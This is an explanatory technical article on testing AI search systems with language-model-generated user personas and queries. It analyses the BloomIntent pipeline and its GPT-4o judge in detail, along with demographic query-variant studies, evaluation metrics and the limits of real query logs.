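# Simulated user personas as a source of test queries for AI search: how the queries are generated and how far they can be trusted

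## Why AI search is tested with simulated users

A query is the words a user types or says to a search system, and it is often very short. *BloomIntent* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example *Hawaii honeymoon*, which could come from someone who wants to choose a hotel, find things to do on the islands, or read what other newlyweds thought of the trip. Even the longer query *Hawaii honeymoon accommodations* could come from someone comparing hotels or someone looking for a cheap package. The goal behind a query is called the search intent. To test a search system against an intent, developers write the intent out as a sentence, such as "Check promotions for Hawaii honeymoons", so that a judge can decide whether the results meet it.

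An AI search system retrieves web pages and uses a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to write an answer from them. The answer appears alongside or instead of a ranked list of links. People who build these systems need test queries that resemble what users ask, and often they have none. They can have a language model write the queries by playing a series of imagined users. A persona is the description of an imagined user that the model receives, such as a couple on a tight budget or a first-time traveller who would rather watch a video than read. A program that produces an imagined user's queries or messages is called a user simulator.

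### How developers have evaluated search

The oldest standard method for testing search systems, the Cranfield methodology, dates from the 1960s. It uses a test collection, which *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (Balog and Zhai, 2024) describes as a fixed set of documents, a fixed set of queries, and human assessors' judgements of which documents are relevant to which query. Anyone can run a new system on the same collection and compare its score with those of older systems.

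For ranked lists, a common score is nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which Järvelin and Kekäläinen introduced in 2002. In its simplest version, each result has a relevance grade, and the score divides that grade by the base-2 logarithm of the result's rank plus one. A page at rank 3 therefore counts half as much as the same page at rank 1. The total, divided by the total for the best possible order, gives a number from 0 to 1. Suppose the intent is to compare hotel prices, three pages have the grades 2, 1 and 0, and a system lists them in the order 1, 0, 2:

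- The system's order: 1/1 + 0/1.58 + 2/2 = 2.00
- The best order: 2/1 + 1/1.58 + 0/2 = 2.63
- nDCG = 2.00 / 2.63 = 0.76

For someone who wanted couples' reviews, the first page might be the only useful one, and the same list would score a perfect 1. But almost all test collections hold one wording of each need and one set of judgements, so they can't represent both people.

Better scores on test collections may not mean better results for real users. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, by Balog and Zhai, cites two studies from around 2000 in which systems that had won on test collections showed no improvement when real people used them. It also cites a 2006 study by Turpin and Scholer, which found no significant relationship between a search engine's score and how well people did on a search task with it. Balog and Zhai nonetheless consider test collections a reasonable,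 even reliable, way to decide which of two systems is better.

A more basic problem is that the judgements in a test collection apply to documents that existed when the assessors did their work, while an AI search system writes a new answer each time. *User Simulation in Practice* (Gohsen, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues, 2025) notes that the method marks a fixed set of responses as relevant out of an almost infinite space of relevant ones. nDCG also can't score a paragraph, because a paragraph isn't a ranked list. Evaluators can still score the pages that the system retrieved, but this doesn't assess the written answer.

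The written answer narrows what the user sees. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI*, compared Google's ordinary links with four AI search engines. On the queries where the engines had least in common, the ordinary links covered about 60% of the concepts at the median, Google's AI Overviews 51%, and GPT-4o with an optional search tool 47%. Those engines date from September 2025, and the gap may have changed since. A gap is unsurprising because ten links for *Hawaii honeymoon* can serve both someone looking for hotels and someone looking for reviews, whereas a single short answer has to favour some users over others.

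Human raters, another long-established tool, score the results for a query, but they first have to guess what the searcher wanted. Choi and colleagues object that this guess rests on the rater's common sense or imagination and may be far from any actual user's goal. A rater judging a list of links can check that several likely goals each get a link, but the score for a single written answer depends heavily on which goal the rater picked. The range of possible goals has also grown. *Search Arena* (2025) sorted real prompts to search-connected chatbots into nine kinds of intent, which include factual lookup and recommendation but also creative generation and text processing, where the idea of a relevant page doesn't fit.

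Search services also keep a query log, a record of what real users typed and did. *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors* describes a real search session by its author, Ted, a privacy researcher whom the European Commission paid for advice on sharing such data. Ted typed "grand prix", clicked nothing, and less than two seconds later typed "grand prix attack", which is a chess opening. Ted spent 1.5 seconds on a chess.com page and 37.8 seconds on a Reddit page, and did not return to the results after clicking a video. From this Google can learn that some people who type "grand prix" mean chess, and that the Reddit page was probably more useful than the chess.com one.

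Companies run A/B tests, which show two versions of a service to different users and compare what they do. Balog and Zhai report that industry regards these tests as the most direct measure of quality. But nobody can rerun the experiment, a bad version annoys real customers, and a system that exists only as a design has no users to observe. AI answers also remove much of the evidence, because someone who reads the answer and closes the page leaves the same record of behavior whether the answer was right, useless, or wrong and believed. Kirsten and colleagues cite work arguing that AI search disrupts the feedback loops that ordinary web search relies on.

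A controlled study with recruited participants avoids some of these problems, since the researcher can ask people what they wanted and whether they got it. But such studies are expensive, and a participant who repeats a task is influenced by having done it before.

### Why real query logs are hard to get

A developer with a good query log could take test queries from it and add intents afterwards, but most developers have no such log, partly for privacy reasons. In 2006 the internet company AOL released some twenty million queries from over 650,000 users for research, with the users' names replaced by numbers. People identified several users from their queries alone. AOL withdrew the file within days, but it had already been copied. More recently, according to The Next Web's *Google's top differential-privacy scientist tells the EU its data-sharing plan can be reversed in two hours*, a Google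 team took query data anonymised by a method that the European Commission had proposed and re-identified individual users within two hours.

Google also has a commercial reason to keep its log to itself, which makes its warnings harder to weigh. The European Union's Digital Markets Act obliges the company to share anonymised search data with competitors, but almost none accepted its first offer, in 2024. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026) attribute this to Google's anonymisation method, which removed between 90 and 100% of unique queries. Tech Policy Press' *A Counterproposal to Google's Approach to Anonymizing Search Data* estimates that it removed more than 99% of distinct queries and 42% of total query volume. The remaining queries were common ones, which every search engine sees anyway. Systems struggle with rare queries, which make up a sizeable share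 of searches. According to Ted, 15% of Google's daily queries are entirely new.

The Commission's final decision, of 16 July 2026, requires a much fuller release, but it will still omit queries that matter for testing AI search. Google must drop any query containing a word or name that fewer than 50 people searched for in the past year, and any query longer than 95% of those in the same language. The length rule is likely to remove the several-sentence requests that a chat box encourages. AI chatbots with a search function may apply for the data only if they already have at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU, which excludes products that have not launched. Google has until January 2027 to settle the price.

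Even a complete query log would record only what people asked one existing system. Balog and Zhai (2025) point out in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* that a log reflects the version of the system in use at the time, so it cannot establish what people would do if the system changed. People who have learned that search engines work best with keywords type keywords. Someone who would ask an AI system to plan a ten-day honeymoon around a nut allergy and a fear of small planes has probably never typed that request into an ordinary search box.

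### From rule-based simulators to language models

Researchers were simulating users of search systems before the web existed. In 1965 Blunt used simulation to study how the set-up of a retrieval system, including its staff, affected cost and response time. In 1973 Cooper generated artificial queries and documents, but did not consider whether the retrieved documents were relevant. The field grew in the 2000s, mostly using hand-written rules and simple probability models. In 2012 Baskaya and colleagues gave their simulated searchers rules such as "start with two words, then keep replacing the second", and found that queries of two or three words worked best when the searcher had little time. Interest then faded until conversational search systems revived it around 2021. Language models made it possible to simulate users who could hold a conversation. Gohsen and colleagues report that the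 first three information retrieval shared tasks (contests in which many teams work on one problem) built around simulated users took place in 2025. In two of them simulated users conversed with the entrants' systems, and in the third the entrants built simulators to predict a real searcher's next query.

In Balog and Zhai's definition, a user simulator takes in a task, a system, the user's characteristics and the interaction so far, and returns the user's next action, which may be a query, a click, a follow-up question or giving up. To evaluate a system, researchers have many simulated users attempt many tasks with it, then measure what the users gained and how much effort it took. In this view, a test collection is already a crude simulation of a person who types one fixed query and never misjudges a document. The advantage of an explicit simulator is that others can inspect and change its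 assumptions about the user.

Their 2025 article compares the ways of building a simulated user. Rules are easy to understand and adjust (one can make a simulated user more patient and see what happens), but they are rigid. Models trained on logs predict behaviour more accurately, but they are opaque and need large amounts of log data, which most developers lack. A language model needs no logs and takes instructions in plain words, but it tends to invent behaviour and is hard to give human limits, such as fatigue or a poor memory. Language models have a decisive advantage in writing queries because they don't need to restrict the vocabulary or form of the query. Older simulators needed those restrictions because a query can be any string of words, whereas a click simulator only chooses among ten links.

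### Finding failures and estimating performance

Developers use simulated queries for two purposes that are easy to confuse. One is to find failures, and a single query can be enough for this, however rare the user it represents. For example, a persona who uses a wheelchair might ask about Hawaiian beaches, and the system might recommend one that can be reached only by a cliff path. The query need not be typical, but it has to be one that somebody could plausibly ask, or engineers will waste time on it. Surprising queries are welcome too. The four search specialists who tried Choi and colleagues' method valued it for revealing user needs they had overlooked.

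The other purpose is to estimate how well a system serves its users. This is much harder, because the simulated queries must also match real ones in wording and in how often each kind occurs. Suppose a system satisfies 90% of people comparing hotel prices and 40% of people looking for couples' reviews. If the simulator produces the two intents equally often, the system appears to satisfy 65% of users. If nine in ten real users are comparing prices, the true figure is 85%, so the estimate is 20 points too low even if every simulated query is realistic. Either mix would reveal the weakness with reviews equally well. The risk of a wrong estimate is a practical concern because simulated queries do differ measurably from logged ones.

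Comparing systems with each other sits somewhere between. Balog and Zhai argue that a simulator need not be perfect to show which of two systems is better, since this asks less of it than measuring a system's actual usefulness. The usual check is Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings that runs from -1 (one is the reverse of the other) to 1 (identical). It counts the pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the number of pairs. Suppose real queries rank four systems A, B, C, D and simulated queries rank them A, C, B, D:

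- Pairs in the same order: 5
- Pairs in the opposite order: 1 (B and C)
- Kendall's tau = (5 - 1) / 6 = 0.67

With only four systems, swapping B and C lowers tau by a third of a point, even if the two were practically tied. Tau is therefore a rough measure when only a few systems are compared.

In support of their view, Balog and Zhai cite research from 2000 showing that test collections with incomplete relevance judgements still rank systems in much the same order. That research does not show that the order would hold if the queries themselves were replaced, and the only way to find out is to score the same systems on both real and simulated queries. The rank correlation, tau, measures how well the two orderings agree, but the scores can differ even when tau is perfect. If four systems score 0.50, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35 on real queries and 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75 on simulated ones, tau is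 1, and a developer choosing between them loses nothing by using the simulated set. But the simulated scores would badly mislead a developer who wants to know whether the best system is good enough to launch.

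## One pipeline from search logs to evaluated intents

The *Hawaii honeymoon* example comes from BloomIntent, a method that Choi and colleagues developed at the Korean university KAIST with partners including Naver, which funded the work and runs one of South Korea's two most popular search engines. BloomIntent takes a short query, uses language models to describe different people who might have typed it and what each wanted, and scores the search engine's results page against each goal. Nearly every step uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The prompts and attribute lists are public, and Choi and colleagues compared the output with real logs and human ratings.

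### Building the personas

The personas start from real search logs. For each of three topics (shopping, places and general knowledge), Choi and colleagues drew 100 search sessions from one week in November 2024, using only people who had made more than 100 queries that week. They gave GPT-4o the queries, the pages people clicked and the time they spent there, and asked it for attributes that would explain why two people typing the same query might expect different answers. They also told it to "Be very creative". They ran the prompt three times and grouped the overlapping results by hand.

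This produced seven dimensions for shopping, six for places and seven for knowledge, each with five possible values. On price sensitivity, a shopper can be a discount seeker, a value hunter, a luxury buyer, someone focused on quality, or someone who doesn't much care about price. Someone looking for a place may prefer maps, ranked lists, pictures and video, long descriptions, or summaries of other people's ratings. The dimensions cover only how people search and what they want from the results, not their age, sex or occupation.

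Some of the values would be hard for a model to use. The "Batch/High-Interaction Shopper", for example, generates many clicks and long sessions, which gives little idea of what this person would type. "Exploratory Browsing" is a value of both purchase intent and search goals, although the prompt asked for dimensions that don't overlap. The sample also leaves out occasional searchers, since few people make 100 queries in a week. A developer without a log couldn't repeat this step but could borrow the published lists, though the habits of heavy Korean users may not carry over.

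For each query, BloomIntent also retrieves search results to give the model web context before it writes anything. It fetches the top ten results from Google and the top five from each of several sections of Naver (web pages, blogs, forums, shopping and maps). GPT-4o condenses them into a summary of at most 200 words. For *Hawaii honeymoon*, the summary might include the islands couples choose and current package prices, which a model relying on its training data could get wrong.

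GPT-4o then combines attributes into personas that suit the query. For *Hawaii honeymoon*, one persona could be a deal-oriented novice who is still gathering background information, and another could be a critical evaluator who trusts other travellers' recommendations. The personas are thin because Choi and colleagues let a single attribute define one and require only a brief reason why such a person would search in a particular way. They describe ten personas as the maximum per query, but their prompt sets ten as the minimum. Either way, ten personas with five queries each provide the 50 queries required for the next step.

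### From personas to queries

GPT-4o writes the personas and their queries in response to a single prompt. The deal-oriented novice might produce *Hawaii honeymoon packages* and the critical evaluator *Hawaii honeymoon reviews*. Choi and colleagues call these expanded queries because each one repeats the original and adds at most two words, a limit based on how people refine their searches in real logs. A separate prompt, which includes the web context but no attributes, produces another 50, bringing the total to as many as 100 per original query. GPT-4o then removes duplicates.

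The prompts contain many rules for queries, which Choi and colleagues illustrate with the clothing brand Patagonia. The rules allow *Patagonia Synchilla reviews* (Synchilla is a fleece) but exclude *Patagonia smartphone launch*, because the company doesn't sell phones, and *Patagonia popular*, because it is too vague. Queries must consist of nouns, and questions are forbidden, so "Is Patagonia Synchilla good?" has to become *Patagonia Synchilla reviews*.

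These rules produce tidy queries, but real users are often vague or clumsy. One of the shopping attributes, the "Ambiguous Query Issuer", describes people whose queries are vague or misspelled, so GPT-4o can receive that trait along with an instruction not to act on it. The prompt also includes a warning against giving the attributes more weight than the web context, which limits how far a persona can move a query from the obvious refinements.

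In the tests, 180 original queries produced 9,873 expanded queries after duplicates were removed, about 55 each. If GPT-4o wrote the full 100 for each original query, about 45% of its output was duplicates. Asking for more queries or more personas doesn't guarantee more variety.

### From queries to intents

An expanded query can still reflect several goals, as *Hawaii honeymoon accommodations* did, so BloomIntent turns each one into explicit intents. GPT-4o first picks up to three intent types from a list of 11, such as "find specific information", "evaluate usefulness of an item" and "pick best item(s) from all the useful ones". OpenAI's o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, then writes one sentence of at most 15 words for each type. One published intent is "Explore popular shopping destinations and recommended items for a Hawaii honeymoon." A final filter removes vague, redundant or implausible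 sentences.

The types come from laboratory research in which 27 people worked on journalism tasks, such as preparing an interview, and then marked their intentions while watching a video replay of their searches. In *Data Requirements for Evaluation of Personalization of Information Retrieval*, Belkin, Hienert and colleagues (2018) warn against confusing intentions of this kind, which are steps in a search, with the search's overall goal. A person looking for a hotel may use one query to learn what is available and the next to compare two candidates. BloomIntent uses the labels for steps to write overall goals. This mostly works, because "pick the best item" is also a sensible goal, but "evaluate specificity of an item" is a strange thing to want from a search engine. The example in the prompt is someone who searches for laptop recommendations, finds the results too broad and wants narrower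 suggestions.

Choi and colleagues dropped nine of the original 20 types, including "access a web site/home page", because these did not suit the evaluation. People who type a brand name just to reach its site are therefore poorly represented, although "find a known item" covers some of them. For the 60 queries that they later showed to search specialists, the pipeline produced an average of about 65 distinct intents per query, with a range of 29 to 125.

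### Scoring a results page against each intent

BloomIntent scores the page that the search engine returns for the original query. For *Hawaii honeymoon*, it judges one results page about 65 times, each time for a person with a different goal. The expanded queries are used only to derive intents and never go to the search engine. A developer still needs a source of original queries, and Choi and colleagues took theirs from a search log.

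GPT-4o, acting as the judge, receives the query, one intent, and the titles and preview texts on the page, and returns a score with a short explanation. It does not see the linked pages or any result that consists only of images or video. Choi and colleagues therefore removed intents that ask for images or video, but the attribute lists still describe people who prefer them. If such a persona leads to an intent that a video on the page would satisfy, the judge can mark the page as a failure because it can't see the video.

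The judge scores satisfaction as yes or no, and relevance, clarity and reliability from 0 to 2. The definitions in the body of the paper differ from those in the judge's prompts. Choi and colleagues define relevance as a match in topic, whether or not the information is complete, but they instruct the judge to decide whether the content lets users reach their goal. They define clarity as how readable and well organised the content is, but they have the judge assess whether the top two sections of the page meet the intent. A top score for reliability also requires a result that fully satisfies the intent. All four scores therefore partly measure satisfaction, so they are not independent tests of a page.

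Developers would otherwise have 65 verdicts to read per query, so BloomIntent groups similar intents. A separate OpenAI model turns each intent sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm repeatedly merges the closest groups. GPT-4o then names each cluster. A developer sees the clusters as circles on a chart, sized by the number of intents they contain, with average satisfaction along one axis. For *Hawaii honeymoon*, Choi and colleagues imagine a cluster about comparing resorts, which a table might serve better, one about planning, which calls for itineraries, and one about reviews. A large circle for resort comparisons means that the models wrote many different sentences about comparing resorts, which is not evidence that many couples want to compare them.

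### How close the queries come to real ones

Choi and colleagues sampled common queries of one to three words from a year of a commercial search engine's logs. They chose 180, with 60 on each of the three topics, to include both queries after which people clicked on much the same pages and queries after which they clicked on many different ones. Common queries are a sensible place to begin because there are enough logged searches to check against. But search companies need simulated users least for these queries, and the results may not hold for rare ones.

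The logs contained 7,427 follow-up queries that people made after searching for one of the 180 original queries, or about 41 per original. Choi and colleagues compared each of the 9,873 simulated queries with all the real follow-ups for the same original and recorded its similarity to the closest one. They measured similarity with BERTScore, which uses a language model to represent each word in context, matches the words of one text with the most similar words of the other, and averages the similarities. The scores for the closest matches averaged 0.83 and ranged from 0.663 to 1.

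That mean is hard to interpret without examples. The simulated query *Health insurance enrollment* and the real query *Health insurance enrollment procedure* are nearly the same, and they scored 0.936. But *Beams limited edition* and *Beams Japan* scored 0.742, although they share only a clothing brand's name and someone searching for one may have no interest in the other. The mean is about halfway between these two scores.

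The score would also be high for almost any expanded query, because the queries being compared share so many words. Choi and colleagues counted a follow-up as real only if it contained the whole original query, and BloomIntent's expanded queries normally contain it too. Any two queries that begin with *Hawaii honeymoon* will look alike. In *Sim4IA-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for predicting a searcher's next query, simple rule-based simulators also reached high similarity because they stayed so close to the original queries. A useful control would have been to add common words such as "price" or "review" to each original query and measure how much lower the results scored.

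The comparison excludes people who started again with different words, such as *Maui resorts for couples*. It also excludes people whose first results were good enough, because Choi and colleagues kept only follow-ups that seemed to come from dissatisfaction. They accept this limit because they consider unmet needs the important ones.

The comparison also runs in only one direction, from simulated to real. Suppose people who typed *Hawaii honeymoon* went on to add "packages", "reviews", "weather" or "budget", and a simulator wrote only *Hawaii honeymoon packages*, *Hawaii honeymoon package* and *Hawaii honeymoon package deals*. There are two ways to average:

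- Simulated to real: each simulated query has a close real match, so the average is high.
- Real to simulated: "reviews", "weather" and "budget" have no close match, so the average is low.

Choi and colleagues report the simulated-to-real average. They label it "recall" in the appendix, but recall normally measures the other direction, the share of real cases that a method finds. This average shows that what BloomIntent generates is seldom far from what people type, but not how much of what people type it misses. Later work measures coverage directly.

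Five outside raters judged the 491 queries with the lowest similarity, about 5% of the total. Even in this group, a majority of raters found 84% relevant to the original query and 86% plausible. The 68 implausible queries are less than 1% of everything BloomIntent generated. If low similarity is a fair guide to poor quality, the overall share of implausible queries may be about that low, but nobody rated the rest.

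Raters judged a query plausible if searching for it would help someone accomplish a realistic task. A query can meet that standard even if nobody would type it. For relevance, raters considered whether a user would be likely to make the refinement, but they were still guessing. Neither rating distinguishes a query that a thousand people make every day from one that a single person might make in a year.

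### Whether the intents are realistic

Choi and colleagues next compared BloomIntent's intents with those of a simpler method. This baseline, adapted from an existing query expansion technique, asks o3-mini in one short prompt to list ten intents behind a query, without attributes or web context. For 33 queries, three raters judged whether each of 20 intents per method was realistic and, if so, whether it was novel, meaning a valid but unexpected angle. The table gives the average counts out of 20.

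| Topic | Realistic, baseline | Realistic, BloomIntent | Novel, baseline | Novel, BloomIntent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 9.82 | 19.91 | 1.55 | 5.00 |
| Places | 11.91 | 17.27 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Knowledge | 16.82 | 19.55 | 4.09 | 0.36 |
| All | 12.85 | 18.91 | 2.06 | 1.91 |

BloomIntent's intents were clearly more realistic than the baseline's, and the baseline did not do better on any query. BloomIntent's intents were also easier to evaluate. Raters thought one could tell whether a search result had met the goal for an average of 19.45 of its 20 intents, against 16.03 for the baseline.

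On novelty, however, BloomIntent and the baseline are level overall, because BloomIntent's advantage in shopping offsets a large deficit in knowledge queries, where only 4 of its 220 intents were novel. Choi and colleagues say the deficit arose because many of the baseline's novel intents were implausible or incoherent. This doesn't fit their procedure well, since raters judged novelty only for intents they considered realistic, and they considered 84% of the baseline's knowledge-query intents realistic. A likelier explanation is that BloomIntent's many rules and filters keep its intents close to the obvious.

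Automatic measures of variety on 60 queries also gave mixed results. One measure is the average similarity in meaning between pairs of intents for the same query, so a lower score means more variety. BloomIntent scored 0.600 and the baseline 0.611, a tiny difference, though BloomIntent was ahead on 45 of the 60 queries. On variety of wording, measured as the share of word sequences that don't repeat, the baseline scored 0.70 and BloomIntent 0.59, with the baseline ahead on 56 queries. Choi and colleagues call BloomIntent's intents "semantically richer", but a 0.011 gap in similarity is weak evidence for that.

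BloomIntent's gain in realism could come from the personas, the web context, the intent types, the filter, or just a longer and more careful prompt. The pattern across topics points towards the web context, since the gap is widest for shopping, where a model needs current information about what a brand sells, and narrowest for general knowledge, where its training is usually enough. On one place query, only 1 of the baseline's 20 intents was realistic, against 15 of BloomIntent's, as one would expect if o3-mini had not recognised the name. The raters could also see BloomIntent's web summary while they worked, which would make intents based on that summary look more sensible than others.

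BloomIntent writes half of its expanded queries with personas and half without, but neither the paper nor its appendix compares the two halves. It is therefore unknown whether the personas made queries more varied, more realistic or closer to the logs. In *Sim4IA-Bench*, simulators that used personas matched real queries slightly less well than large models without them, though their queries were more diverse. Matching one person's next query is a different task from BloomIntent's, which is to cover many people, but the result gives no reason to assume that personas make queries more lifelike.

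### How far to trust the automatic judge

The pipeline's last step is the one whose errors reach a developer most directly, because the satisfaction scores are what the developer acts on. Choi and colleagues had three trained search evaluators who worked with Naver rate results pages against up to ten intents per query, and compared the majority verdict with GPT-4o's. The satisfaction comparison covers 1,614 pairs of query and intent:

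| | Judge: satisfied | Judge: not satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: satisfied | 623 | 144 |
| Experts: not satisfied | 307 | 540 |

The two agree in 72.1% of cases. Some of that agreement is luck, because a judge who answered at random, but with the same proportion of yeses, would still match the experts 49.6% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

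- Kappa = (0.721 - 0.496) / (1 - 0.496) = 0.45

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.45 is moderate. Agreement was lower on the three scores with a middle grade, between 55% and 61%. It was especially low for the middle grade itself, where the judge matched the experts on relevance only 27.5% of the time.

But the experts also disagreed with one another, splitting two to one on satisfaction in 31% of cases. The judge matched them 79% of the time when all three agreed, but when they split, it matched the majority only 56% of the time, hardly better than chance. Choi and colleagues conclude that much of the judge's error reflects ambiguity in the task.

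This is partly right. The reported counts allow a fairer comparison, between the judge and a single expert. Two experts picked at random agree on every unanimous case and a third of the split ones, or 79% of cases overall. The judge, GPT-4o, agrees with a randomly picked expert 71% of the time. A human expert would also fall well short of perfect agreement, but GPT-4o is still about eight points worse.

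The judge is also more lenient than the experts, calling the page satisfactory in 58% of cases compared with their 48%. The satisfaction prompt makes this more likely because it allows results that don't answer the query directly to pass if they are "clearly related and useful". The table is fairly encouraging for a developer looking for failures, since the experts agree with 79% of the failures the judge reports, but the judge misses 36% of the failures that experts would find. The ten-point overestimate is a serious problem for a developer measuring what share of goals the search engine meets.

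Other language-model judges share the bias. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, tested four small open models on passages that human assessors had already graded. When the models judged passages as relevant or not, they overrated 19–45% and underrated 2–11%. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right, so a developer can't find the bad verdicts by looking for low confidence. Summarising a passage without changing its meaning also lowered its grade, which is a concern when the judge sees only short previews.

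A judge that scores too generously can still rank systems correctly if it inflates all their scores equally. Choi and colleagues did not test this for BloomIntent because they scored only one search engine.

Using the same model in both the search system and the judge can make the scores misleading. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) tested this on 60 systems from a 2024 retrieval contest. A language-model judge initially ranked the systems much as human judges did. After the researchers used the same judge to reorder each system's results, Kendall's tau between its ranking and the human ranking was only 0.63, and the top systems' scores were inflated. In BloomIntent, GPT-4o writes most of the test and also grades it, but as far as the test design shows, it played no part in producing the results page. If the system being tested were an AI search system built on GPT-4o, the judge might score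 its answers highly for reasons that have nothing to do with users.

GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one might judge better. Splitting an intent into separate requirements might also help, because checking whether a page lists prices for a week on Maui is easier than deciding whether it would satisfy an imagined honeymooner.

### What search specialists wanted from it

Choi and colleagues recruited four search specialists from a commercial search company, with between one and 16 years' experience. In 90-minute sessions, the specialists used the tool to decide where to look. One did not fully trust its verdicts but found that it "definitely helps me spot where I should look deeper". The same specialist entered *carry-on luggage liquid* and found a poorly served cluster of intents about how the rules differ between countries. The proposed fix was a link to a comparison by country, provided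 such intents were common.

BloomIntent doesn't measure how common each intent is. A general search engine shows much the same page to everyone who types a given query, so improving the page for one intent may push down results for another. The specialists needed to know which intents to prioritize, so they asked for weights. They often suggested matching the intents to real follow-up queries and counting how often each occurs. This would be a sensible addition for Naver, which has the search log, but developers who use simulated users because they have no log couldn't do it.

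### Moving from results pages to AI answers

Choi and colleagues scored only conventional Korean-language results pages on three topics. They propose extending the method to generative search systems such as Perplexity, but did not try it. Part of BloomIntent should transfer easily, since a judge can assess a written answer against an intent without a ranked list or a fixed set of relevant documents.

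Deciding what to ask the system is harder. A single written answer to *Hawaii honeymoon* can't serve 65 goals, so scoring it against all of them would produce many failures that no writer could avoid. It would make more sense to send a separate query for each intent and judge each answer against the goal behind it. The simulated queries would then be the actual test input, so their wording would matter far more than it does in BloomIntent, where they never reach the search engine. BloomIntent's current prompts would be a poor source of these queries because they allow only two extra words, require nouns and forbid questions. Someone talking to an AI system may ask a question, mention a budget and a nut allergy, and go on for several sentences.

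## What goes into a persona, and which traits change queries

In BloomIntent, a persona is a set of search habits that GPT-4o inferred from logs. Other simulators build personas from a person's age and first language, from millions of machine-written biographies, or from interviews with people who have just finished searching. All of these methods rely on the assumption that the traits in a persona change the queries roughly as they would for a real person.

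A trait can change what someone wants. For example, a rich couple planning a honeymoon may look for villas, while a poor couple may look for hostels. A trait can also change how someone words a need that other people share. The effect on wording is easier to test, because researchers can give many people or personas the same need and compare their queries.

Alaofi, Gallagher and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generative LLMs Create Query Variants for Test Collections?*, measured how much a model varies its wordings of the same need, called query variants, without a persona. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 one worked example and a set of backstories, short texts explaining why someone needs a piece of information. Crowd workers had already written about 57 different queries per backstory. GPT-3.5 reproduced at least 10% of these exactly, and at most 19% when small differences such as word order were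 ignored. For each topic, the top ten results for the human queries included 191 different documents in total, against 94 to 105 for GPT-3.5's queries. The larger number of human queries doesn't fully explain the gap, because each added human query also brought in more new documents than each added GPT-3.5 query. Personas are one way to try to add the missing variety.

### Demographic sketches

Two years later, Alaofi, Ferro and colleagues (2025), in *Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM*, gave GPT-4 a set of users to imitate. They took 129 queries from the 2021 and 2022 contests of TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, and had GPT-4 rewrite each one in 18 ways:

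- Six personas, with different ages, education, first languages and devices. They include Emily, a scientist; Anne, a retired nurse who prefers voice search; and Noah, a curious child.
- Eight user groups that each have one property: child, senior, native speaker, non-native speaker, novice, expert, mobile user and voice user.
- Four changes to the text that involve no user: paraphrasing, reordering the words, switching between keywords and natural language, and misspelling.

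GPT-4 received a short prompt to consider the original query's intent and the profile, then write three searches that kept the query's meaning and that someone with that profile would be likely to write. As a control, GPT-4 also wrote variants with the profile removed from the prompt. There were 7,353 variants in total.

The table shows some variants of one query and the nDCG of two retrieval systems on each. BM25 matches words, and ANCE uses a neural network to match meanings.

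| Profile | Query | BM25 | ANCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | What to do if antibiotics cause nausea | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Emily, scientist | Coping strategies for nausea resulting from antibiotic use | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Noah, child | How can I feel better if medicine for sickness makes me throw up? | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Non-native speaker | What should one do when antibiotics make feel sick | 0.07 | 0.13 |
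| Voice user | Please find solutions for dealing with nausea caused by antibiotic medication | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| Paraphrase | What to do when antibiotics make you queasy | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Keywords | Treatment for nausea from antibiotics | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Emily's wording makes the BM25 results much worse and the ANCE results better, so a persona can make one system look better than another. Noah's query no longer mentions antibiotics. A page about painkillers that upset the stomach would answer it but not the original query, so its low score may partly reflect a change in what is being asked.

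Pairs of native English speakers, recruited online, checked a tenth of the variants. They first judged whether each variant meant the same as its original, and a variant passed only if both said yes. For the six personas, 92 to 100% of the checked variants passed, compared with 72% for the expert group and 67% for the child group. Some of the doubtful variants changed the question. For example, Emily's version of "how much magnolia bark to take for anxiety" is a search for research studies on the bark, but the original searcher wanted a dose.

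The raters also judged whether a variant fitted its profile. For the personas, they chose between the right one, one of the others, and "equally likely". Alaofi and colleagues counted "equally likely" as a pass, so a query with no trace of its persona could pass. Two raters answering at random would pass 44% of the variants. The pass rates for Priya (55%) and Antonio (62%) are not far above that, while Emily's was 87%. Raters recognised mobile and voice users best, at 95% and 100%, though the only alternative there was the opposite group.

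Alaofi and colleagues acknowledge that these checks measure whether the queries match the raters' ideas of children or non-native speakers. No children or non-native speakers took part. The persona-free control is more informative. For every profile except the non-native speaker (17 of 18), the variants shared significantly fewer words with the original than the control variants did, so the profile changed the wording. GPT-4's non-native queries were also no easier to read than its native ones, although someone with a limited English vocabulary would probably use simpler words.

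### What the sketches do to scores

To see whether the variants would change an evaluation, Alaofi and colleagues scored 15 retrieval systems on the original queries and on the variants from each profile. The new queries retrieved passages that no human assessor had judged, which made up more than 40% of the top-ten results, so they had GPT-4o grade the passages. At first they showed it the original query to describe what the user needed, and it gave higher grades to the passages that this query had retrieved. They then replaced the query with a written backstory, which is worth doing in any test that compares wordings.

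The profiles moved the rankings moderately. Kendall's tau between any two profiles averaged 0.69 to 0.77, so 12 to 15% of system pairs swapped places. The usual threshold for treating two test collections as equivalent is 0.9. But almost all of the swaps were between systems too close to tell apart under either profile. Practically no system was significantly better than another for one profile and significantly worse than that same system for a different profile.

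Even this shift may not be due to the personas. The four text changes, such as paraphrasing and misspelling, used no persona but changed the system rankings about as much as GPT-4 playing Emily or Noah did. Their tau was 0.76 on the 2021 queries and 0.69 on the 2022 ones.

The differences between users were larger. On the 2022 queries, the systems served the child group worst, and non-native speakers and novices also got significantly worse results than the original queries did. Experts, native speakers, seniors and mobile users got significantly better ones. (The 2021 queries are harder to interpret because the contest's organisers had probably tilted the document collection towards the original wordings.)

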